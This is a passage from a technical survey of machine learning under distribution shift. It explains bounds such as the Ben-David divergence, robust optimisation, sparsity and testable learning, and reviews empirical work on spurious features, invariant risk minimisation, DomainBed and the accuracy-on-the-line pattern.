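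The changed rule accounted for over half the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs of places or years in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) When the changed rule accounted for most of the loss, a model's accuracy in the original setting was also a poor guide to its accuracy in the new one. Among models trained on Californian incomes, accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. For the constructed age shift, the figure was 84%.

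The 87% figure needs some caution. The 169 pairs come from just seven settings, and many share a state, so they are far from independent. The method also splits the distribution only into P(x) and P(y|x), not into P(y) and P(x|y). Label shift changes P(y|x) whenever x leaves the label uncertain, so the method counts it partly as a changed rule, and reweighting may have been able to correct some of these cases. But *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a retitled version of the same work last revised in 2025, extends the analysis to eight data sets and 172 pairs and again finds that changes in P(y|x) are the most prevalent. Methods designed for robustness did no better there than ordinary ones.

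Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are responsible, as with the smokers above. A census record, for example, doesn't include the local cost of living or the state of the job market. They expect the problem to be milder for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. This is reasonable, but their data don't test it.

Jin and colleagues found that reweighting was just as inadequate in two projects where many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The projects included 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Jin and colleagues treated one site as P and another as Q, reweighted participants by characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology, and computed a 95% prediction interval for the result at the second site. The intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. Sometimes they did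 worse than intervals that assumed no shift, because the method underestimated the uncertainty left after reweighting.

Jin and colleagues also compared the change in the participants' characteristics with the change in the rule, dividing each by the standard deviation of the quantity that shifted. On this scale, the change in the rule was usually smaller, and it tended to be larger where the characteristics had changed more. Reweighting can still fail when the change in the rule is smaller, because the characteristics may explain little of the outcome. Suppose they explain 4% of its variance. In units of the outcome's standard deviation, the part they explain then has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the rest has one of 0.98. A covariate shift of 0.3 units moves the average outcome by 0.06, which reweighting corrects, but a change in the rule of only 0.15 units moves it by 0.147, which reweighting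 leaves in place.

So the visible shift in the characteristics gives some indication of the size of the invisible shift in the rule. Jin and colleagues assumed that the rule changed no more than the characteristics did, and obtained intervals with valid coverage that were much shorter than worst-case ones. They limit the claim to sites that were trying to do the same thing and differed by accident, which excludes a site that deliberately recruited only middle-aged people instead of students.

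### Many small random changes

A model in Jeong and Rothenhäusler's (2024) *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* may explain this pattern. It divides all possible combinations of input and label into m cells of equal probability, multiplies each cell's probability by an independent random factor, and rescales the total to 1. This changes every part of the distribution a little, including both P(x) and P(y|x), without favoring any direction. If the outcome is partly noise that the shift doesn't affect, such as the random assignment of treatments in an experiment, P(y|x) will tend to change less than P(x), as Jin and colleagues observed.

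Under this model, the average of any quantity over n training examples differs from its average under Q by an approximately normal error, with variance

(1/n + δ²) × Var

where δ² measures the strength of the shift and Var is the quantity's own variance. The shift behaves like extra sampling noise that more data can't remove. With δ² = 0.001, 10,000 examples from P are worth about 909 from Q, and even an unlimited number are worth only 1,000.

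Weighting individual examples does little to correct such a shift, because the weights can be unstable or undefined and have no fixed rule to rely on. Jeong and Rothenhäusler instead weight each whole data set by how closely it resembles the target. They tested this by predicting incomes in Texas or Washington State from Californian data, then added data from Puerto Rico. The error stayed low after the addition, and the method was more robust than weighting all examples equally or by importance.

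Real shifts fit the model to varying degrees. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, compared sales records from ten stores and found roughly the inflated normal errors the model predicts. In a US health survey that measured lead in blood, some pairs of years, such as 2001 and 2005, showed hardly any shift, while 1999 and 2017 differed more systematically than random changes would explain.

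Zhang and Rothenhäusler also showed that a little information about outcomes can improve a model. For survey years at least ten years apart, they adjusted a model using only the later year's averages by race, including the average lead level. With averages from 800 people, this reduced the mean squared error by 31%, compared with 19% when they reweighted the old data to match the same averages. With averages from just ten people, adjusting the model reduced the error by 21%, and reweighting reduced it by 11%.

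## What can be proved about an unseen distribution

Reweighting requires P to cover Q and some factor of the distribution to stay fixed. The total variation bound requires neither, but it allows any error rate when P and Q don't overlap. Stronger guarantees exist, but each depends on an assumption about how P and Q are related, and these assumptions can be only partly tested with data.

### A distance that depends on the models

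Total variation distance counts every event to which P and Q give different probabilities, including events that affect no model under consideration. Shai Ben-David and colleagues replaced it with a divergence tied to the class of models, H. Take two models in H and compare how often they disagree with each other under P and under Q. The divergence, div(P, Q), is the largest gap between these two frequencies for any pair in H. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the 2010 version of the resulting bound. Leaving out sampling error, it is

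R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + div(P, Q) + λ

where λ is the lowest total of R_P and R_Q that any single model in H achieves.

The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves λ. Whenever h mislabels an example, either h disagrees with h* or h* is wrong too, so

R_Q(h) ≤ Pr_Q(h ≠ h*) + R_Q(h*)

Replacing Q by P changes the probability of disagreement by at most div(P, Q). Under P, the two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so Pr_P(h ≠ h*) is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Adding these inequalities gives the bound, because R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) = λ.

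The divergence can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. We consider rules of the form "these two models disagree on x" and find the one that best separates training inputs from deployment inputs. If that rule is right 60% of the time on equal numbers of each, the estimate is 0.2. But the sampling error is large. For a class of VC dimension 10 and 10,000 inputs from each distribution, Redko and colleagues' formula adds a margin of about 0.57 at 95% confidence. With a million inputs from each, the margin is still about 0.07.

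The divergence never exceeds the total variation distance, but it can be just as useless. In the example of the cats and dogs with a red pixel, one rule reports the animal and another swaps the animals when the pixel is yellow. These rules never disagree under P and always disagree under Q, so the divergence is 1 if H contains both. Aaronson and colleagues say that the divergence is virtually never small in the cases that matter in practice.

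The joint error λ can't be estimated from unlabelled deployment inputs alone, because it depends partly on concept shift. If one rule in H is correct under both P and Q, λ is 0. If the inputs stay the same but every deployment label is reversed, a model with risk R under P has risk 1 − R under Q, so λ is 1. Anyone who uses the bound without deployment labels is therefore assuming that one model in H has low risk under both P and Q.

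### Making the inputs look alike

The bound seems to support transforming the inputs so that P and Q become indistinguishable, and training a model that is accurate on the transformed training data. Domain-adversarial networks do this with two networks. One computes features from the input, and the other predicts from those features whether the input came from P or Q. Training adjusts the first network until the second does no better than chance.

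This makes the training error and the divergence small, but it can make λ large. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an example in which the input is a single number x. Under P, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −½. Under Q, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 1½. The rule that assigns label 1 when x is between −½ and 1½ makes no errors under either distribution, so λ is 0 for any class that contains this rule.

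Adding 1 to every negative x and subtracting 1 from every positive x makes the two input distributions identical, both uniform between 0 and 1. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half under P and to the lower half under Q, so any prediction at any point is wrong under exactly one of them. Every model therefore has R_P + R_Q = 1, and λ rises from 0 to 1. A model that fits the training data perfectly is wrong on every deployment example. The transformation has turned a covariate shift into a concept shift.

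A change in label frequencies causes a similar failure without such a contrived transformation. Suppose 10% of training patients and 50% of deployment patients have pneumonia. If the transformed inputs have the same distribution in both groups, any model that uses them flags the same share of patients in each, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this sum from an information-theoretic distance between the label frequencies, but here it gives only about 7 points.

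They also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer digit recognition from one image collection to another. In four such tasks, accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. The decline is consistent with the theory because the collections had different label frequencies, but overtraining could produce a similar curve for other reasons.

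### Two worlds that no learner can tell apart

No algorithm can avoid these problems for inputs that P never produces, and the proof takes a few lines.

Two worlds can have the same training distribution P and the same distribution of deployment inputs but different correct labels. In the first world, a rule f gives the correct label for every input. In the second, the correct label agrees with f on the support of P and is the opposite everywhere else. Any learner given only training samples and unlabelled deployment inputs therefore produces the same models with the same probabilities in both worlds.

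Suppose an input x lies outside the support of P, and the learner's model gives it the same label as f with probability q. The model is then wrong about x with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, which averages ½. If Q gives total probability s to inputs outside the support of P, the expected risk averaged over the two worlds is at least s/2, so it is at least s/2 in at least one of them.

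In the hospital example, the training data contain no children, but children are 20% of deployment patients, so s/2 is 10%. Adding more adult records doesn't lower it. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help either, because that assumption holds in both worlds. In each world, one fixed rule labels both the training and the deployment data. A guarantee about the children has to come from an assumption that excludes one of the two worlds.

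### Preparing for the worst of a set

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from a set U of distributions that deployment might follow. It chooses the model whose highest risk over that set is lowest:

minimise over h: the maximum of R_Q(h) over all Q in U

If the true Q belongs to U, the maximum is a guarantee, apart from sampling error.

Suppose the hospital can choose between two classifiers. Classifier A is wrong on 4% of outpatients and 20% of intensive-care patients, and classifier B is wrong on 9% and 10%. If U contains every possible mix of the two groups, the worst mix for both classifiers is all intensive care, where B has the lower error rate. But if the mix stays as it was in training, with 5% of patients in intensive care, A's error rate is 4.8% and B's is 9.05%. Choosing B would then nearly double the errors to protect against a shift that may not happen. B has the lower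 error rate only when more than a third of patients are in intensive care. If the hospital could rule out an intensive-care share above 20%, the worst-case error rates would be 7.2% for A and 9.2% for B, and minimizing the worst-case error would mean choosing A.

A larger set makes the guarantee safer but less useful. If U contains all distributions, then for every classifier it includes a distribution that produces only examples the classifier gets wrong. Every classifier's worst-case error rate is 100%, so the objective can't rank them. With log loss, the objective can rank them, but the best classifier assigns every patient a 50% chance of pneumonia, because any firmer prediction would have a higher loss if it were wrong.

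Making U small is also not enough if its contents are chosen without thought. Suppose U contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1 from P. The worst case then adds 10 percentage points to every classifier's error rate (up to the limit of 100%), so the classifier with the lowest risk under P is still chosen. Robust optimisation changes the decision only if U reflects some knowledge of which changes are plausible. If U contains only reweighted versions of P, it also excludes any group absent from P, such as the children.

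### Green, grue and rules with few features

Aaronson and colleagues connect the red pixel to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1946 puzzle. In their version, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030 and blue from then on, and "bleen" means the reverse. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The puzzle is why we should expect emeralds to be green in 2031 rather than blue.

Goodman argued that green seems simpler than grue only because of the language we use. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", green is the more complicated concept, because it means grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards.

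Aaronson and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of input features a rule uses. Describe each stone by the date and by whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses one feature, and the grue version uses both. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the F available features. Suppose the true rule f is k-sparse, and let d be the VC dimension of the rules allowed on any fixed choice of k features. Their theorem says that with

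n ≥ C × (d + k log F)/ε × log(1/(δε))

training examples, where C is a constant, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Every k-sparse rule h that fits all the training examples has an error rate of at most ε under every Q that agrees with P on the features used by f or h. On all other features, Q can differ from P in any way.

The proof uses the fact that whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that h or f uses. If those features have the same joint distribution under P and Q, then h is wrong equally often under both, so an i.i.d. bound on its error under one also holds under the other. The term k log F comes from searching for the right features, and it grows slowly, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it. The theorem doesn't specify C, so it can't be used to calculate how many examples to collect, but it does explain how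 a model can stay accurate under a new distribution when the total variation distance is 1.

The red pixel example shows why the features of h have to match as well as those of f. Let x₁ be the animal and x₂ the pixel's color, with 0 for red and 1 for yellow. The rule that swaps the animals is "x₁ exclusive-or x₂", which gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. It fails in deployment because x₂ has changed, even though the true rule uses only x₁, whose distribution has not changed. A learner that prefers rules with fewer features would avoid this mistake. But if two features always agree in training, each gives a one-feature rule that fits, and sparsity doesn't help choose between them.

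An exact match is a strong requirement, so a second theorem allows partial overlap. If an event defined by the relevant features has probability at least ε under Q, its probability under P must be at least r times as large. The number of examples needed then grows by a factor of about 1/r. If intensive-care patients make up 5% of cases under P and half under Q, r is 0.1, and the hospital needs roughly ten times as much data. When no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee is much weaker. The error rate is then at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training risk in the class. If opt is 2%, λ is 5% and r is 0.1, this bound is 70% plus ε.

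Aaronson and colleagues also used US census data from 2024 to train models on 81,451 Californians and test them on 58,797 Texans. The models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and a penalty controlled how many of the 711 input columns each model used. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) for three of the models was as follows.

| Columns used | Held-out Californians | Texans |
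|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| about 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| about 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

A test in California would have given no reason to avoid the densest model. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't confirm the theorem, because they compared the two states one column at a time and nobody knows which features the true rule depends on. Part of the drop may also have come from columns for categories found only in California, which were zero for every Texan.

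The argument's answer to Goodman depends on the choice of features. If the second feature were "emerald before 2030 or sapphire after it", the grue rule would use one feature and the green rule two. Aaronson and colleagues accept this, and assume that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as sight and sound. They also extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features, so that it holds however the axes are rotated. The puzzle remains, because no rotation turns green into grue.

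### A learner that can decline

The guarantees so far leave the user to decide whether the assumptions hold. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, build part of that decision into the learner. It receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and either returns a model or declines. In the simplest version, one rule from a known class labels both distributions correctly, and the learner must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

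1. Soundness: if it returns a model, the model's error rate under Q is at most ε.
2. Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it returns a model.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always declining. Neither condition restricts the deployment inputs in any way.

One method works when the true boundary is a line through the origin. Suppose the inputs have two features and the training data determine the boundary's direction to within one degree either way. The lines that remain possible form two thin wedges covering 4 of the 360 degrees around the origin. Outside the wedges, these lines all give the same label, so the label is certain even for inputs far from any training example. The learner measures the fraction of deployment inputs that fall inside the wedges. If that fraction is 0.5%, the error rate is at most about 0.5%. If it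 is too large, such as 30%, the learner declines to make predictions.

This fails when the boundary can lie far from the origin, because nearly all training examples may then have the same label and provide almost no information about the boundary's direction. In such cases, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, the average values of products of features. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, a polynomial that fits the true rule well under P also fits it well under Q. Comparing moments takes more computation as the degree rises. With 100 features, there are about 5,000 moments up to degree 2 and 4.6 million up to degree 4.

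For Gaussian training inputs and a linear boundary, combining the two methods takes a running time of F raised to a power of order log(1/ε). Moment matching alone needs a power of order 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1, the two exponents are about 2 and 100, up to constants. Known ways to compute the Ben-David divergence take exponential time even for linear boundaries. Klivans and colleagues prove that for some classes, including convex regions under a Gaussian distribution, any learner of this type needs time exponential in F even though it may decline, which is considerably more than ordinary learning needs.

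The certificate also can't detect a change that affects only the labels. If every deployment label is reversed but the inputs are unchanged, completeness still requires the learner to return a model, which will be wrong on almost all inputs. This doesn't contradict soundness, which assumes that one rule labels both distributions. When Klivans and colleagues drop that assumption, the guaranteed error rate becomes a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, and they prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

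### What data can check

| Guarantee | What has to be true | What unlabelled deployment inputs can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David bound | Models in H disagree about equally often under P and Q, and one of them is accurate under both | How often the models disagree | Whether any model is accurate under both |
| Robust optimisation | Q belongs to the chosen set | The mix of known groups | Whether error rates within each group have changed |
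| Sparsity theorem | One rule with few features labels both distributions, and P and Q match on its features and the learned rule's | The match on the learned rule's features | Which features the true rule uses, and whether it has changed |
| Testable learning | One rule from a known class labels both distributions, and the training inputs have a suitable distribution, such as a Gaussian | Everything the certificate needs to know about the deployment inputs | Whether the rule has changed |

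Labelled examples from Q can test the entries in the last column, and enough of them make the examples from P unnecessary. Redko and colleagues describe a bound for a model trained on a weighted mixture of labelled examples from P and Q. The bound is lowest with no weight on the examples from P once there are more than about d/A² labelled examples from Q, where d is the VC dimension and A is the divergence plus λ, including the margin for estimating the divergence. For d = 10 and A = 0.1, this threshold is about 1,000 examples. It is only a rough guide, because the weights minimise an upper bound on the error instead of the error itself, and A contains the unknown λ.

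## Why trained networks rely on patterns that do not carry over

Several rules can fit the same training data, and the theorems so far don't determine which one a network will learn. Under empirical risk minimisation, a network can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict the label in the training sample, whether or not the relationship holds elsewhere. A feature that predicts the label under P but not under Q is called spurious. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues describe a network that learns to tell cows from camels in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). In the training images, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on cows at the beach.

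### When color beats shape

To measure this effect, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits:

1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%. The digit's shape now predicts the final label at most 75% of the time.
3. Color the image green for label 0 and red for label 1, but use the wrong color with some probability. This is 20% in one training environment (a data set collected under one set of conditions), 10% in a second, and 90% in the test environment.

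Across the two training environments, color matches the label 85% of the time. When color and shape conflict, color is right with probability

(0.85 × 0.25) / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 65%

so the most accurate rule for the pooled data follows color every time and ignores shape. In the test environment, that rule is right 10% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
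|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| The same, on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (explained below) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The first network scored 87.4%, above the 85% that any rule could be expected to reach on fresh images, so it must also have memorised some of the flipped labels. Otherwise the training worked as intended. More data from the same two environments would only confirm that color is the better predictor, and a held-out test set from them would not reveal the problem.

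A spurious feature can predict a target better than a genuine cause can, because effects are often less noisy than causes. Suppose X₁ causes Y with noise of variance 10, and Y causes X₂ with noise of variance 1. The best least-squares prediction of Y puts a weight of 1/11 on X₁ and 10/11 on X₂. If someone then sets X₂ to a million, the prediction rises with it, but Y does not change.

The training data contained evidence that color was less stable than shape. Color was right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape was right 75% of the time in both. Pooling and shuffling the data erases that difference. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original MNIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would be alike. Shuffling makes the i.i.d. assumption more accurate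 for the data set, but it discards the information about which patterns vary across environments.

### Equal on P, different on Q

In Colored MNIST, the best predictor under P has to use color. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that many failures instead occur because the training procedure is underspecified, meaning that it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from P. Some of these models may do well on Q and others badly, and which one the procedure returns depends on arbitrary details. The two rules for the red-pixel photographs are an extreme case of underspecification.

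D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all starting from the same pretrained network. The table gives the mean accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

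| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Two ResNet-50s with indistinguishable accuracy on ImageNet can easily differ by five percentage points on pixelated images. A network's ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted images. The spread in accuracy on ObjectNet was small, but two ResNet-50s gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

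Ten versions of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for every familiar camera type, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly for the new one.

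Choosing which copy to deploy requires either a test on data resembling Q or a training method that favors the right kind of rule, because a larger test set from P is not enough to decide between them.

### Training for the worst group

One such method applies the robust optimisation of the previous section to groups within the training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) minimise the loss on the group where it is highest.

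The result of worst-group training depends on how the groups are chosen. In Colored MNIST, following color gives error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, and following shape gives 25% in both, so worst-group training picks color if the environments are the groups. If the groups are the four combinations of label and color, it picks shape, because following color is wrong on every image in two of the groups, while following shape is wrong on 25% of each group. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses. Color predicts the label better than shape under any weighting of the two training environments.

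Sagawa and colleagues formed groups from combinations of the label and a known spurious feature. Their Waterbirds data set consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are the smallest group. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words like "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. The accuracies on the worst group were as follows.

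| Data set | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Changing the objective did not help on CelebA until training was also stopped early. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups, so the worst-group objective has almost nothing left to reduce. Importance weights lose their effect during long training for a similar reason. Stopping early prevents the perfect fit, as does an L2 penalty a thousand or more times the usual size, at least on the two image tasks. Training must then accept a higher loss in one group to lower it in another, and the objective determines the balance between them.

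Early stopping with the ordinary objective reduced accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 6.7%, because misclassifying 56 images hardly affects an average over 4,795. Combined with worst-group training, it lowered average accuracy by one to four points, which seems a reasonable tradeoff. The larger drawback is that somebody has to know the spurious feature in advance and record it for every training example.

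### One predictor for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation is an attempt to avoid naming the spurious feature. It needs only a record of which environment each example came from. The model has two parts, a representation Φ that computes features from the input and a predictor w that turns the features into an output. Arjovsky and colleagues require one w to be optimal in all the training environments at once:

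minimise over Φ and w: the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over environments e,
subject to: no other predictor on top of Φ has a lower risk in any environment

For log loss and squared error, the constraint means that the same features must have the same expected label in every environment. Shape meets this constraint, but color does not, because a red image has label 1 about 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Domain-adversarial networks, by contrast, do not constrain the relationship between the features and the label.

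This optimisation is hard to solve because each constraint contains another minimisation. The practical version fixes w as multiplication by 1 and penalises the squared slope of each environment's risk as the multiplier moves away from 1. The penalty is positive if scaling the outputs up or down would lower the risk in some environment. On Colored MNIST, this version raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%, not far below the accuracy of the network given no color information.

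Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST, the method's own showcase, to two bits, one for shape and one for color. They found that the practical penalty can be zero for a predictor that uses both. In their example, shape is wrong 10% of the time, and color is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments. A predictor that outputs 0.96 when the bits agree and 0.29 when they conflict passes the scaling test in both environments. It also has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, so the method selects it. When color is wrong 90% of the time, the selected predictor has a squared loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for empirical risk minimisation, which the method was meant to improve on, and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. All three follow shape when forced to give a yes-or-no answer,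 so they differ in confidence but not in accuracy.

The exact version also has problems, which Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analysed for normally distributed features in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). Suppose two spurious features average 1 and 3 for positive examples in one environment, and 3 and 1 in another, with the signs reversed for negative examples and the same spread throughout. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 for positive examples in both environments, so it passes the test. In a third environment with averages of 1 and 1, the sum would average 2 and fail. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, the method finds the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of spurious features, and otherwise relies on spurious features. Photographs presumably have many such dimensions, and few data sets have more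 than a handful of environments.

For nonlinear models, they show that some predictor almost satisfies the objective and behaves like the invariant predictor near the training data, but like empirical risk minimisation far from it. The result does not show that training would find this predictor, but nothing in the objective steers training away from it. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, add that a representation can pass the test while leaving out some of the label's causes, and then fail when those causes shift.

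### What careful comparisons found

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for learning from several environments and testing on a new one, but had usually evaluated them with different networks and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, and compared nine methods on seven image data sets, using 45,900 trained networks. Each run held out one environment for testing.

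Plain empirical risk minimisation averaged 67.0%. The best specialised method averaged 67.2%, invariant risk minimisation 66.0% and worst-group training 65.5%. On the four data sets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison, their plain baseline also beat the best published averages, by 0.8 to 2 points. They credit a larger network, random alterations of the training images, and careful tuning. (Their worst-group training used the environments as groups, so the result doesn't count against groups built around a known spurious feature.)

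Tuning is part of the problem. If a method's settings are chosen on a validation set drawn from the training environments, the choice favours settings that preserve the patterns the method is supposed to discard. On Colored MNIST, with each environment used in turn for testing, invariant risk minimisation tuned this way had an average accuracy of 51.8%, against 52.0% for the plain method. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings by accuracy in the test environment, the averages were 70.2% and 58.5%. So invariant risk minimisation can find the stable feature, but a user would need labelled data from Q to know that it had.

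In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) identified two ways that information about the test environment gets into these rankings. The first is choosing settings by test accuracy, which gained 1.26 points on one group of test environments, more than any method's average lead over the plain baseline in DomainBed. The gain fell to 0.72 points when the same settings had to serve three test environments. The second is that nearly all of these networks start from one already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which resemble many of the test images. When Yu and colleagues reran ten methods without those labels, their order changed.

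### Accuracy on the line

If specialised methods rarely help, spurious features may matter less than Colored MNIST suggests. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence for this in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models on various training sets and tested each on data from P and from a shifted Q. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On many pairs of data sets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

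| Trained on | Tested on | Models | Variation explained by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A new collection made the same way | 1,060 | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | A new collection made the same way | 219 | 99.6% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places (pretrained models) | 66 | 88.1% |

Accuracy usually fell under Q, but by an amount that could be predicted from accuracy on P. On the CIFAR-10 test, nearest-neighbor methods and random forests lay on the same line relating the two accuracies as deep networks did, and training for longer or on more data moved a model along that line, not off it. The total variation bound does not imply this pattern, since it allows models with equal accuracy on P to differ widely on Q. If the pattern is general, models can be made more accurate on Q by improving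 their accuracy on P.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to this pattern. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on slides from a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the pattern. And a line fitted to models of very different quality can explain nearly all the variation without helping to choose among 50 networks with the same score, which was the problem D'Amour and colleagues described.

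Later critics argue that the benchmarks produce the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), the claim is that most popular test sets don't contain the kind of shift that makes spurious features harmful. Colored MNIST shows how this could happen. Take a family of models that follow color on a fraction c of images and shape on the rest. Their accuracy on the training environments is 75 + 10c percent. If color matches the label q percent of the time under Q, their accuracy there is

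75 + (q − 75)c

When q is 80, the models that rely most on color are still the most accurate under Q, even though color is less reliable there than under P, so accuracy under P and accuracy under Q rise together. When q is 10, the most accurate model under P is the least accurate under Q. Models score worse on a benchmark for using a spurious feature only if that feature becomes less reliable than the alternative.

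Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a distribution shift exposes reliance on spurious features. They show that under these conditions "accuracy on the line", the strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, disappears. They find that most of the leading data sets they audited still show this correlation, and they recommend building benchmarks around natural upheavals such as a pandemic. Their account of what the benchmarks fail to test is convincing, but it doesn't establish how often harmful shifts occur in deployment. A benchmark selected because it lacks this correlation can't establish that either.

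An average can also hide a harmful shift that is already in the data. Suppose color gives the right answer 95% of the time in one half of Q and 65% in the other. The average is 80%, so the overall line still slopes upwards, but in the second half the models that are more accurate under P do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets with a method called OODSelect. They found them in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. A search through many subsets will turn up some reversals by chance, but the examples in these subsets have recognisable content in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A reversal that also appears in models not used for the search would be even stronger evidence.

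Mislabelled training data can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) study label noise combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. To fit a wrong label, a network has to distinguish that example from its correctly labelled neighbors, and nuisance features let it do so. Relying on them may do little harm under P but a lot under a Q that changes them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error under Q for a linear classifier, and demonstrate the reversal on synthetic and real data. They also find that larger data sets don't remove the reversal and may make it worse.

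The original measurements, which cover many models and several real shifts, are still valid. But the line is a poor basis for trusting a model on a new Q, because the same training data can produce a rising line under one shift and a falling line under another.

### Better features or a wider P

Pretraining on a large and varied collection often improves accuracy on unfamiliar images. BiT, which was pretrained on the much larger JFT-300M collection, scored twice as high on ObjectNet as ResNet-50, although it was also a bigger network. Pretraining may help because it produces features that carry over to new kinds of images, or because the pretraining collection already contains images like those in the test. In the second case, pretraining has widened P to cover Q.

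Deleting every pretraining image that closely resembles a test image and training again directly tests whether those images caused the gain on the test. Deletion also makes the pretraining set smaller, so the fair comparison is with a network trained after the same number of images were removed at random. If both networks do about equally well on the test, the similar images were not responsible for the gain.

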